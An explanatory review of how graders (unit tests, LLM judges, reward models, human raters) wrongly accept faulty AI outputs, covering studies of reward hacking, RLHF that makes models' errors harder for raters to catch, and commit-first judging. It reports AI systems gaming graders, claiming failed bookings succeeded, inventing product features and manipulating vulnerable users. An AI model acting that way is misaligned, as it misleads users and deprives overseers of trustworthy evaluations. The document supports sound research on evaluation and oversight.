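# Outputs that pass inspection but fail in use, and how graders can catch them

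## Four ways to check a piece of work, and how each can be wrong

AI systems now write programs, proofs, plans and engineering designs, and someone or something has to decide which to keep. A grader is anything that accepts, rejects or scores an output, such as a person, another model, a test suite, a simulator or a proof checker. People rely on a grader's verdict when they use an output. Developers also rely on it to train models and choose among candidate outputs, so a grader's mistakes can lead a system to produce outputs that pass the grader but fail in use.

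Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Characteristics of Code Generation Errors*, went through code that six language models had written for HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python exercises. Each exercise comes with unit tests, which call the code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the right answers. One exercise asks for a function that rewrites a number in another base and returns the digits as text. GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022, produced a function that amounts to this:

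```python
def change_base(x, base):
    digits = ""
    while x > 0:
        digits = str(x % base) + digits
        x = x // base
    return digits
```

For the number 8 in base 3, the loop runs twice, takes a remainder of 2 each time, and the function correctly returns "22". The code reads well and passed every HumanEval test for the exercise, but none of the tests used 0. For 0, the loop never starts, and the function returns an empty string instead of "0". Wang and colleagues found 19 solutions like this by hand, all of which had passed their tests.

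### What each kind of check needs

In a judgment-based check, a reader reads or looks at the output and decides whether it is acceptable. This requires little besides a competent reader, so it is often the only option when nobody can run the output or state exactly what it should do. A language model used as the reader is called an LLM judge.

These judges have become good at reviewing short programs. Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, had six current models review self-contained Python and Java functions of a few lines. When asked only for a verdict, the models accepted about 1% of the buggy functions. One of them, Claude Haiku, traced a faulty greatest-common-divisor function from the inputs 35 and 21 to 14 and 21, and pointed out that the next call repeated the same two numbers. But judges also miss errors. In *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge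 for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025), 37% of the mistaken acceptances were cases where the model had not noticed wrong behaviour, such as a missing check that the description explicitly asked for.

An execution-based check runs, simulates or builds the output and observes what happens. It needs inputs, an environment to run in, and some way to tell a right result from a wrong one. It tests only the inputs that somebody chose, which is how `change_base` got through. The check itself can also break without anyone noticing. Farrag found that in one published version of MBPP, another set of Python exercises, the test code defined its comparisons but never called them, so it passed any program that loaded, including 252 with known bugs. Once Farrag added the calls, all 252 failed.

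In a formal check, a program confirms that the output satisfies a formal specification. A specification is any statement of what the output is supposed to do, and a formal one is written in a formal language. This is a large improvement over testing because a proof covers every possible input. But the proof doesn't show that the specification captures what was intended. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a sorting program whose specification requires the output to be in increasing order. A program that ignores its input and returns an empty list meets that requirement, since nothing in an empty list is out of order. The specification should also have required the output to contain the same items as the input.

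*DafnyCert* (2026) describes an earlier study of three formally verified distributed systems. The researchers used a small patch to switch off the handling of duplicate requests, and the patched version still passed verification.

An adversarial check is an active search for an input or an argument that shows the output to be wrong. It needs a searcher who is motivated to find faults, unlike a reviewer who mainly wants to clear a queue. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) describes EvalPlus, a tool that automates this search for the HumanEval programming exercises. It uses a language model to generate awkward inputs, alters those to make many more, and compares each program's answers with those of a reference solution. One ChatGPT function was supposed to list the common elements of two lists in sorted order. It sorted them correctly but then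 converted the result to a Python set, which keeps no order. The original tests missed this error, but EvalPlus exposed it by using the list 6, 8, 1 for both inputs. EvalPlus raised the average number of tests per exercise from fewer than ten to 764, and the models' measured success rates fell by as much as 28.9%.

A counterexample is conclusive evidence of a flaw because anyone can run it again. If a search finds none, the work may still be flawed, because a different searcher or more effort might find one.

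In practice people combine the four checks, and none of them is always the strictest. Farrag took programs that had passed the strongest public tests but that at least one model had rejected after reading them, and looked for inputs that would break them. A systematic search found 39 defective programs beyond those already known, and in 29 of these a model had already named the defect that the tests missed.

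### False accepts, false rejects and base rates

A false accept is a faulty output that the grader passes, and a false reject is a sound output that it fails. Many papers call these false positives and false negatives. The false-accept rate is the share of *faulty* outputs that the grader passes, and the false-reject rate is the share of *sound* outputs that it fails.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that whether a check tends to accept bad work or reject good work depends on what it tests and who built it. Programs that compare a final answer with an answer key mostly err by rejecting correct answers. For example, one that matches text may reject "0.5" when the key has "1/2". Unit tests written by people mostly err by accepting faulty code. LLM judges also err mostly by accepting bad work, and researchers have got some of them to approve a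 response consisting of a single colon.

Model-written tests can instead be far too strict. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), model-written test suites caught 94% to 99.8% of wrong solutions but accepted only 19% to 42% of correct ones. The suites that accepted a known good solution rejected at most 5% of the other good ones, so trying a new suite on a trusted solution first looks like an easy precaution.

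How far a user can trust an accepted output depends on both rates and on the base rate, which is the share of candidates that work. Suppose a system produces 1,000 candidates, 100 of which work, and the grader passes 95% of the working ones and 20% of the rest. It accepts 95 good outputs and 180 bad ones, so 65% of the outputs it accepts fail, even though it judges 815 of the 1,000 candidates correctly.

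| Working candidates per 1,000 | False-reject rate | False-accept rate | Accepted | Of these, faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5% | 20% | 275 | 180 (65%) |
| 100 | 0% | 20% | 280 | 180 (64%) |
| 100 | 5% | 1% | 104 | 9 (9%) |
| 500 | 5% | 20% | 575 | 100 (17%) |

Cutting the false-accept rate to 1% or starting with better candidates greatly reduces the faulty share of accepted outputs, while removing false rejects hardly changes it. In general, if a share *p* of candidates works, and the false-accept and false-reject rates are *a* and *r*, the faulty share of accepted outputs is (1 − *p*)*a* / [(1 − *p*)*a* + *p*(1 − *r*)].

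When most candidates are sound, the same arithmetic makes the rejections less reliable instead. Farrag projects that if 10 of 100 submitted programs have bugs, a model giving bare verdicts would reject 9.9 of those and 3.3 of the sound programs. A quarter of its rejections would be mistaken, even though it rejects under 4% of sound programs.

### How graders steer a system

The simplest way to use a grader for more than inspection is best-of-n selection, which means generating *n* candidates and keeping the one with the highest score. A similar method is to keep generating until an output passes. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) shows why extra attempts help only up to a point. They make it more likely that some output passes, but they don't change the chance that a passing output is faulty. In the example above, that chance is 65%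 no matter how many attempts fail first. Passing outputs from weaker models were more often faulty, as one would expect from the base rate, and many weaker models could not match a single attempt by a much stronger model however often they tried. When returning faulty code carried a penalty, the best number of attempts was often below ten, and for some weak models it was zero.

Reinforcement learning goes further and changes the model itself. In a common version, the model makes several attempts at a task, the grader scores each one, and the training procedure compares each score with the group's average. If two of eight attempts pass, with a pass scored as 1 and a failure as 0, the average is 0.25. Training then makes attempts like the two above the average more likely and attempts like the six below it less likely. If one of the two was a false accept, training reinforces that attempt too.

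When there is no test to run, developers often start from human preferences. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the method, usually called RLHF, in three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then show people pairs of responses, record which one each person prefers, and use those choices to train a reward model, which gives any response a single score that predicts raters' preferences. Finally, they train the language model with reinforcement learning, using the reward model's scores.

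The usual formula turns the gap between two scores into a probability: P(*i* preferred to *j*) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*rᵢ* − *rⱼ*)). A gap of zero means an even chance, and a gap of 2 means that raters should prefer the higher-scoring response about 88% of the time. Only the gap matters, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the probabilities. A reward model's score therefore ranks responses by how much raters would like them, but has no natural level at which a response works.

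### Why steady bias matters more than random noise

Suppose the grader with the 20% false-accept rate errs at random, so every faulty output has the same one-in-five chance of passing. A second grader also passes 180 of the 900 faulty outputs, because it accepts anything that includes a comment saying all tests succeeded, and 180 of them include one. An audit of this batch gives both graders the same false-accept rate, but they have different effects when used to train a model. With the random grader, working outputs pass 95% of the time and faulty ones 20%, so the model's surest way to score well is still to produce working outputs. With the biased grader, any output with the comment passes, so adding the comment is a surer way to score well than producing working outputs.

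When the errors are random, false accepts add the same amount to every output's expected score, and comparing each score with the group's average cancels it. According to Gupta and Joshi, this leaves the true signal multiplied by 1 − *a* − *r*, here 0.75, which is weaker but still points in the right direction. A bias that favours every output equally would also cancel, but one that favours some outputs over others for reasons unrelated to whether they work does damage.

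Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested this on arithmetic with decimals, where they knew every right answer and could plant errors in the grader. Random errors at moderate rates slowed training but left the final result about the same. Then they made the grader accept any response that contained a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the model learned to open with it but mostly still did the arithmetic, and its accuracy levelled off early, at 64.3% by Gupta and Joshi's figures. When the word was "python", the model learned to write imitation code followed by an arbitrary number, and its accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a grader without planted errors.

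The grader's initial error rate did not predict any of this. In another run, the grader accepted near misses on both sides of the right answer. When it accepted them on only one side, its initial false-accept rate was lower, but the final model was worse. Systematic false rejects did less harm. When the grader rejected every answer in English, one model learned to answer in Chinese and kept improving.

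These were small models on one narrow task, with planted errors. Random errors also do harm. Gupta and Joshi cite losses from them of between 0.2 and 30.7 points, depending heavily on the model and the training set-up. *Majority of the Bests* (2025) shows that in best-of-n selection, when noise swamps the score entirely, the winner is no better than a single random draw. Noise also inflates the winner's score, since the top scorer has usually had some luck. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) works out this effect mathematically. A fresh measurement corrects for luck but not for a grader's bias, which recurs when the same grader is asked again.

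Human raters have consistent biases too. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that a reward model will probably learn any bias that raters share, because a shared bias looks the same as a preference in the training data. If developers then optimize hard enough for the reward model's score, real quality can stop rising or fall, which is called overoptimization.

Developers may not be able to tell from the scores that a grader is accepting errors. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) shows that what developers can observe during reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards is in general not enough to detect those errors. The paper's remedy needs audits, which provide information about correctness from outside the grader.

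Programmers distinguish between visible and held-out tests. The results of visible tests can influence the system being assessed, through training or selection or because the model reads them and tries again, while the results of held-out tests never reach it. Stroebl and colleagues selected programs with HumanEval's original tests, then ran those that passed on the much larger EvalPlus suite. If they had used the original tests for both steps, every incorrect program that passed would have counted as a success. A held-out suite can easily become a visible one, for example when a developer compares ten versions of a model on it and ships the best.

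## An experiment on training models for human approval, and the dispute over it

In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind were scaling up the method that became RLHF. They showed people pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot and asked which clip came closer to the desired behaviour. Christiano, Leike and colleagues taught the robot to do backflips with 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour (*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, 2017).

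Another robot was supposed to grasp objects. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), it learned to put its hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to grasp it. The raters saw a flat picture and had little to judge depth by. The researchers solved this particular problem by adding thick white lines to the scene as a depth cue.

Wrong answers about a long text and programs with subtle bugs are harder to expose than the robot, which a second camera would have caught. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether RLHF makes such errors even harder to expose, and concluded that it does so under standard training practices. The paper appeared in 2025 at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, and other researchers have since disputed what it shows.

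### Two tasks and three rewards

The reading task came from QuALITY, a dataset of questions about passages that average 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,700 words. Wen and colleagues cut the choices for each question from four to two, keeping the right answer and the most tempting wrong one. The model had to pick one and argue for it. The programming task came from APPS, a set of difficult problems with an average of 34 unit tests each. A program counted as correct if it passed all of the problem's tests.

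Wen and colleagues trained two versions of the reading model, each with a different reward model. The task-specific reward model learned to imitate people's judgments of earlier answers and arguments about QuALITY passages. The general one learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where users send a prompt to two models and pick the better response.

For programming, Wen and colleagues had too few human judgments to train a reward model. Instead, a program earned a reward of 1 if it passed the two easiest tests for its problem and 0 otherwise. The easiest tests were the ones passed by the most programs from the starting model. This arm of the experiment therefore trained the model to pass weak tests rather than to win human approval. Wen and colleagues defend the tests as a stand-in for approval. In a pilot study, their raters mostly judged programs by writing a few simple tests, 2.4 on average.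 The two-test reward correlated with the raters' verdicts at 0.59, nearly as closely as those verdicts correlated with each other (0.63). But this similarity also makes the outcome less surprising, because raters who rely on simple tests will tend to accept programs that training has selected for passing simple tests.

Human raters then judged outputs from each model before and after training, without knowing which version had produced them. For reading, 35 native English speakers had the passage and three minutes per question, though reading the whole passage at an ordinary speed would take about 15 minutes. For programming, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes per program and could write tests and run the code. Raters earned more for correct judgments.

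| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate | False-accept rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| QuALITY, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| APPS, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any arm, but the false accept rate rose by 24.1 points in the task-specific reading arm and by 18.3 points in programming. The rate covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, about 100 in each arm, so a change in which questions it got wrong can't explain the rise. After training, raters in the task-specific arm did worse than random guessing.

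Raters spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so they had not become lazier. Error rates rose for 71% of raters in the task-specific reading arm, 76% in the general arm and 90% in programming, which means a few gullible people did not drive the averages. The statistical evidence for programming is thin (*p* = 0.049) because that arm had only ten raters.

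Wen and colleagues also ran a control in which they rewarded correctness itself. Accuracy improved, and false accepts rose much less than with the flawed rewards.

### What the raters accepted

One QuALITY question asks whether the Belphins, characters in a science fiction story, are robots or an alien race. Both versions of the model wrongly chose the alien race. The starting model supported this answer with a quotation about how happy everyone was, and the rater objected that it had no bearing on whether the Belphins were robots. The trained model quoted a line in which the Belphins speak of coming from beyond the stars, and the rater wrote that the argument provided "the evidence needed".

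Both versions also invented evidence, but the raters found the trained model's more relevant and convincing. The starting model sometimes argued for one answer and then switched to the other, which made its errors easier to spot, while the trained model usually argued for one answer throughout.

One programming problem describes a queue for cinema tickets that cost 25 rubles. Each customer holds a single note of 25, 50 or 100 rubles, and the program must decide whether a clerk who starts with no money can give everyone change. The starting model's program looked up the notes of the previous two customers without checking that those customers existed, and raters spotted this easily. The trained model's program was also wrong, but it included those checks and passed all five tests that a rater wrote for it.

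The trained model's faulty programs also tended to be harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled branching. On one problem, the starting model put the faulty logic in a short, separate function where raters could find it. The trained model's program used nested loops, so the raters relied on their own tests, and the program passed them all. It passed only 26.8% of the problem's APPS tests, while the more readable program passed 58.3%.

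Wen and colleagues tried to catch such programs with a probe, a small classifier applied to a model's internal activity. The same kind of probe had almost perfectly detected faulty programs written by a model that researchers had deliberately trained to sabotage code. It did little better than chance on the programs from this experiment.

### The re-examination

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll had planned to build on this work and began by rerunning the general reading arm with the original code. They posted their findings on the forum LessWrong in December 2025, and a version appeared at ICLR in 2026. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, they report that they reproduced the basic pattern, in which the reward model's score rose while accuracy slipped. But each of their trained models gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. The starting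 model that Wen and colleagues had released already answered B 88.5% of the time.

This led Chandna and colleagues to look at how the code handled the stories. During training, it cut each story to about 480 tokens, roughly a tenth of the average passage. They used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to check whether the shortened text still contained enough to settle the question, and about 86 to 88% of the examples failed that check. The reward model was given none of the story, only the question, the two answers and the argument.

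A model in this position has little chance of learning to answer correctly, because it usually can't work out the answer and its grader can't recognize it. It can still learn to write arguments that sound good. An appendix to the original paper lists the training inputs, and the passage is not among them, but the main text never discusses the omission.

Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with three changes. They gave the full story to both the model and the reward model, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can take in much longer texts, and had the model reason before answering instead of afterwards. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had fallen from about 52% to about 50%.

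They also ran a version with the newer model and the new prompts, but with the story text missing again. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so the full story clearly accounts for most of the improvement. But even with the text missing, accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose. This contradicts the critique's claim that the original pattern was due "entirely" to the missing text, because changing the model or the prompts was enough to remove the pattern. Chandna and colleagues had the computing budget for only a few long runs and did not separate those two causes.

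For APPS, they found that the code also cut off long problem descriptions. The share affected was about 35% according to their summary and roughly 30% according to their more detailed account. The code also limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense style that raters found hard to follow. They did not retrain the programming model or the task-specific reading model, or repeat the human study.

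### The reply, and what survives

Wen and colleagues replied in a statement included in Chandna and colleagues' LessWrong post. They say they deliberately built flaws into the reward to imitate flawed human supervision, but never prompted or trained the model to deceive and never explicitly rewarded deception. They argue that an exploitable reward does not make the resulting behaviour intentional, because otherwise the behaviour in every experiment that uses human preferences would count as intentional too. They add that popular training software commonly cuts long inputs, and that many companies can't afford to train on long texts. They left the story out of the reward model's input because real raters, working under time pressure, can't check a long document for every answer.

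Their own data give this last point some support. Before training, raters who had the passage and three minutes to use it were still wrong 41% to 43% of the time, so they were getting little out of it. Chandna and colleagues object that in the earlier research Wen and colleagues cite as precedent, judges who could not see the story had other help, such as a tool that checked quotations against the text. The argument about hurried raters also doesn't justify hiding the story from the model that has to answer the question, and a developer who wanted correct answers would not hide it.

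The reply also calls the work a "model organism", a system that researchers build to exhibit a problem so that they can study it. A commenter on the post pointed out that the paper had presented its set-up as natural and contrasted it with studies that use rewards designed to be exploited.

The critique does not challenge the human measurements. Raters accepted more of these models' wrong answers after training, which shows that people can be worse at catching errors from an optimized model even when they try as hard as before. The cause is much less clear. In the reading arms, the training gave the model little opportunity to improve by being right, so the results are weak evidence of how often ordinary RLHF would have this effect. The critique weakens the programming result less, and Chandna and colleagues would be "somewhat surprised" if the cut-off text explained most of the effect there.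 But the model in that arm was never trained on human approval, so none of the three arms shows that well-run training on human judgments makes wrong work harder to catch.

Chandna and colleagues accept that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, but they object to treating this experiment as evidence of how much models mislead people when developers train on the judgments of paid annotators.

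### Graders who see only part of the evidence

The robot hand and the reading experiment have the same flaw, which is that the grader lacked the evidence that separates success from failure. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) works out what follows in theory. Suppose a way of behaving has true average value *J*, and raters who see only part of what happened give it the value *J*obs. On average they overrate it by *E*⁺ in some cases and underrate it by *E*⁻ in others, so

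*J*obs = *J* + *E*⁺ − *E*⁻.

If the behaviour that these raters score highest differs from the truly best behaviour, it has a higher *J*obs but a lower *J*, so its *E*⁺ − *E*⁻ must be larger. Training on the raters' scores must then produce at least one of two problems. The first is a larger *E*⁺, which means that the raters overrate the behaviour more. The paper calls this deceptive inflation, and the robot hand is an example. The second is a smaller *E*⁻, which means that the behaviour corrects the raters' unfair doubts but makes the work itself worse. The paper calls this overjustification, and an example is an assistant that spends half its time writing reassuring progress notes.

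Training can still work when raters see only part of the evidence. Christiano and colleagues' raters saw only brief clips, yet on standard simulated robot tasks, 700 comparisons were enough to nearly match training on the true reward. Problems arise when the missing part determines whether the work succeeded and the model can affect how the visible part looks.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) built a case like this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, with other language models playing the users. (Carroll is also one of the three critics.) A chatbot tried to book a ticket, and the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. The simulated users tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot admitted the error. After training on those ratings, the chatbot often claimed that the booking had gone through or tried to talk the user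 out of the trip.

In another setting, users asked a chatbot for support with problems such as drug use, and only some of them rewarded it for encouraging the habit. Even when these users made up just 2% of the total, the chatbot learned to recognize them from their background details and encourage their habit, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. An audit that sampled users at random could easily miss this. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed no deterioration. Filtering the training data with an LLM judge helped in some settings, but in others the model learned subtler forms of manipulation.

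### Letting raters see the outcome

The white lines in the robot's scene gave raters evidence they had lacked. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to advice by having raters learn the outcome before they give a score. In its main test, a shopper asks a chatbot about three products, and only the chatbot can see the list of features. In one example, the shopper wants an 8K television and none of the three is 8K, so the shopper is better off buying nothing. A chatbot trained on immediate ratings claimed that two of the televisions were 8K.

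Liang and colleagues scored each purchase separately from the shopper's satisfaction. Buying nothing scored 0 and buying a product without the required feature scored −1. A suitable product scored up to 1, depending on how its price compared with the cheapest suitable one. During training on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose steadily while the purchase score fell below zero. When raters saw a simulated outcome before rating, such as whether the television turned out to be 8K, both measures rose.

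A language model supplied the ratings used for training, so this part of the result depends on how well that model imitates shoppers. Liang and colleagues also tested the chatbots with real people, who made better choices with the chatbot trained on outcomes and were more satisfied with it. The method requires someone to know or simulate the outcome, which is much easier for a television's resolution than for a research plan.

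*Machine Bullshit* (2025) measures how often Llama 3 8B claimed that a feature was present, before and after RLHF. The rate rose from 20.9% to 84.5% when the model had no information about the feature, and from 11.8% to 67.9% when it had been told the feature was absent.

Falsehoods that training rewards don't necessarily become harder to spot. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), a model trained to persuade produced fabrications that became more obvious as training continued. When any one version of the model checked them, it wrongly accepted fewer of the later fabrications than the earlier ones. But the model got worse at recognizing fabrications as it trained, so a developer who used the latest version as the checker would lose some of that advantage.

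### A live test with real users

Meta has tested optimizing its chatbot for approval on real users. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict whether a user would react to a message with a heart, which Meta calls a Love Reaction. Users do this for about one message in a thousand. The researchers then trained three versions of a chatbot on a mixture of rewards for helpfulness, safety and predicted hearts. They set the weight on hearts to 0, 0.1 or 0.3 and kept the other weights the same. They randomly assigned users to the versions, and each version received at least a million prompts.

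Hearts rose by 9.7% with the moderate weight and by 28% with the higher one, and the chatbot's tone became more cheerful. Helpfulness and safety scores were lower than for the version that gave hearts no weight, and helpfulness fell further at the higher weight. The reward model also gave lower scores to some justified refusals, because users seldom send a heart after a refusal.

People often use a heart to end a conversation warmly. When the researchers trained the chatbot too strongly to earn hearts, it began ending its messages with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!" This bias came from real users' behaviour, but it was easy to see, and the researchers dealt with it by rebalancing the rewards.

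The live test is better evidence than a simulation for the claim that optimizing for approval changes how real people respond. Its evidence about deception is weaker, because other reward models produced the helpfulness and safety scores and nobody checked whether users were accepting more false answers.

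## Code selected by a language-model judge

Ratings from users can be scarce, as Meta's hearts were, but a language model can rate every output within seconds. Developers therefore often use an LLM judge to choose among programs, prompts or versions of a model. *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (Gozel, 2026) tested what happens to a set of programs when such a judge helps decide which ones to keep.

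### A search that kept the wrong programs

Gozel used four small Python tasks. One was to write a function that merges intervals that overlap or touch, so that (1, 2) and (2, 3) become (1, 3). Claude Sonnet 5, an Anthropic model, wrote eight solutions in each round. Each solution was scored from 0 to 1, with half the score based on the share of visible tests it passed and half on the judge's rating. The search used the two best solutions as the starting point for the next eight. Twelve rounds produced 96 programs, and Gozel also ran each one on held-out tests.

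The judge was Claude Opus 4.8, a larger Anthropic model. Gozel ran it through G-Eval, a ready-made judging template in the DeepEval software package, following DeepEval's documentation and taking the stronger option wherever it offered a choice.

In the first run, 90 of the 96 programs scored at least 0.8 but failed the held-out tests. In a repeat run, 93 did. The average score in the final round was 0.97 in one run and 0.96 in the other, while correctness had settled at 0.667, meaning two of the three held-out checks passed. Every program passed every visible test, so the half of the score based on those tests was always the same, and the judge's ratings alone determined which programs survived.

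The winning program contained the condition `current_start <= last_end + 1`. A function built around it works like this:

```python
def merge_intervals(intervals):
    merged = []
    for current_start, current_end in sorted(intervals):
        if merged:
            last_start, last_end = merged[-1]
            if current_start <= last_end + 1:
                merged[-1] = (last_start, max(last_end, current_end))
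                continue
        merged.append((current_start, current_end))
    return merged
```

For [(1, 2), (3, 4)], the loop first stores (1, 2), so `last_end` is 2 when the loop reaches (3, 4). The condition becomes 3 <= 3, so the function returns [(1, 4)]. It should have returned the intervals unchanged, because 2.5 lies between them. Without the `+ 1`, the condition would be 3 <= 2, and they would stay separate. The `+ 1` would make sense for ranges of whole days, because no day falls between day 2 and day 3.

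The visible test for touching intervals used [(1, 2), (2, 3)]. On this input, the correct condition evaluates 2 <= 2 and the faulty one evaluates 2 <= 3. Both are true, so both programs return [(1, 3)] and pass. The two programs also give the same output on every other visible test. The held-out tests included random intervals, and the first set exposed the bug.

The judge gave the program a perfect score because of the faulty condition. It wrote that the program "correctly handles touching intervals" and cited the merging of (1, 2) and (3, 4) as what the task required. Telling the judge to read more carefully would probably not have helped, because it had misunderstood the task rather than the code. When Gozel had the same model write its own solutions, two out of three failed, with variants of the same mistake.

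The other tasks went better. On a duration-parsing task, 37 programs in one run and 41 in the other scored well but failed the held-out tests, though both runs ended with fully correct programs. On the remaining two tasks, Sonnet wrote correct code from the first round, so the search had no false accepts to exploit.

### Why judges do better on ordinary bugs

Farrag's reviewers, which were also current models, rarely accepted buggy programs and could usually explain and fix the bugs. Other models judged that 99.5% of the explanations identified the planted defect, and 93.1% of the reviewers' proposed fixes passed the task's tests. But nobody had selected Farrag's programs for their appeal to a judge, and most of the bugs were planted.

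Language models find planted bugs more easily than bugs that models make when writing code. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) had twelve models review short pieces of Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware. On the same 42 designs, they missed 28 of 504 bugs made by code-writing models, but 9 of 504 that researchers had planted by changing a single operation. Mahmud suggests that this is because a planted bug often changes one visible symbol, while a model's own bug is in code that the model generated to look right.

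Both of these miss rates are under 6%, but selection can do much more damage. Zhou (2026) showed this in *More Convincing, Not More Correct* without training any model. A small Qwen model wrote 16 programs for each of 120 programming problems and judged them itself. With one program per problem, the judge's acceptance rate was 20 percentage points higher than the share of programs that passed the held-out tests. When the judge chose from all 16, the gap grew to 59 points, while the share passing the tests rose only from 27% to 29%. A larger judge from the same family, choosing from the same programs, still overstated the success rate by 38 points.

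A search can also exploit cues unrelated to whether the code works. In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025) added the comment "correct code" to faulty Python programs, which raised GPT-4o's false-accept rate from 37% to 49% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 19% to 35%. Replacing sensible variable names with 24 random letters also made both judges more lenient, and asking judges to write test cases before scoring did not remove the biases. These models date from 2024, and newer ones may be less susceptible.

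### Making the judge answer first

The remedy that Gozel tested comes from Zhou's experiments on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Zhou had a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model write several answers to each problem and judge them without an answer key. After the model trained on those verdicts, the share of its answers that the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed near 20%.

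Zhou had deliberately kept accuracy low by making the model answer in a terse format that left little room for reasoning. When the model could reason at length, it got most problems right, and the judge overstated its success by only 9 to 13 points. This is expected, because a judge can overstate success only by accepting wrong answers, so its acceptance rate can exceed the true success rate by at most the share of answers that are wrong.

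Zhou then told the judge to solve each problem itself before scoring and to reject the answer if it was unsure. The judge could already see the answer under review, and it still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers. In the version that worked, the judge had to write down its own answer before comparing the two, and the answer under review passed only if they matched. The false-accept rate fell to 1.2%. Both figures come from a sample of 128 problems.

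Gozel calls this commit-first judging. It works whether or not the judge can see the candidate. Zhou's judge could see it throughout. Another judge, which solved all 1,319 test problems without seeing the candidates, accepted about 1% of wrong answers and 97% of right ones.

A judge that solves each problem independently accepts a wrong answer only when it makes the same mistake itself, so its false-accept rate can't be higher than its own error rate. This judge solved 93% of the problems, so its false-accept rate should have been at most 7%. The actual rate was 71.9%, which means the judge was not solving the problems independently, even if its instructions told it to.

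*Competence, Not Accuracy* (2026) similarly models a judge as a solver that gets the right answer with probability *c*. If there are *k* possible answers and the judge's mistakes are spread evenly over the wrong ones, it accepts a given wrong answer with probability (1 − *c*)/(*k* − 1). With *c* at 0.93, that is 7% for a question with two possible answers and 0.7% for one with eleven. Arithmetic problems have many possible wrong answers, which helps explain why Zhou's measured rate was so far below the limit. The estimate is too low when the judge and the writer tend to make the same mistake, as they did with the touching intervals.

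Extra reasoning may account for part of the improvement. When Zhou repeated the experiment with a Google Gemma model, the judge that solved the problems could write up to 2,048 tokens, while the judge that scored shown answers could write only 256. Adding judges was not an adequate substitute, since a panel of three models from different families accepted about 65% of the wrong answers even when all three had to agree.

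Zhou also used the solving judge to provide the training reward. The judge accepted none of roughly 380 wrong answers across three runs, but the trained model's accuracy barely changed.

Gozel examined 24 standard judge configurations in eight widely used evaluation frameworks and found that none used commit-first judging. Nine had the judge reason step by step with the candidate in view, which is close to the version that accepted 71.9% of wrong answers. Gozel traced all nine to a single prompt by following a typo that developers had copied along with it.

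### When the judge's own answer is wrong

Gozel repeated the search with a judge that wrote one solution to each task before scoring began and then compared every program with that solution.

| Task | How the judge worked | High-scoring but faulty programs, out of 96 | Correctness in the final round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging intervals | G-Eval template | 90 and 93 | 0.667 in both runs |
| Merging intervals | Commit-first | 0 and 0 | 1.0 in both runs |
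| Parsing durations | G-Eval template | 37 and 41 | 1.0 in both runs |
| Parsing durations | Commit-first | 50 and 75 | 0.958 in one run, 0.667 in the other |

Commit-first judging eliminated the problem on the interval task but made things worse on the duration task. There, the judge's own solution accepted malformed durations, so a program that correctly rejected them could lose points for differing from it.

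In one run, the programs' final held-out result was 0.667, the same as that of the judge's solution, while their average score was 0.99. In the other run, the programs mostly escaped the error. Gozel therefore concludes only that commit-first judging can lock in the judge's mistake. With the ordinary judge, the search had recovered in both runs, so commit-first judging made things worse here.

Zhou found a similar limit in the experiment with 16 programs per problem. Having the judges commit to their own solutions first reduced the larger judge's overstatement from 38 points to 23, but raised the smallest judge's from 59 to 64 because most of that model's solutions were wrong.

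Matching also becomes a poor test when a task has many good answers. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) gave the judge a reference answer to compare with each output. On questions with one acceptable answer, the reference raised balanced accuracy, the average of the judge's success rates on good and bad outputs, from 0.645 to 0.919. On summaries, which can be accurate in many different ways, the reference led the judge to flag more correct sentences as errors, though the statistical evidence for that increase was borderline. Programs fall between these cases, since two correct programs can look very different but must return the same results wherever the specification determines them.

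### Testing a judge by having it solve the task

If commit-first judging depends on the judge's own solution, a developer can check in advance whether the judge can produce a good one. Gozel asked two models to solve each of the four tasks three times and scored the solutions on the held-out tests. This cost about 15 pence for Opus and 3 pence for Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and cheaper model.

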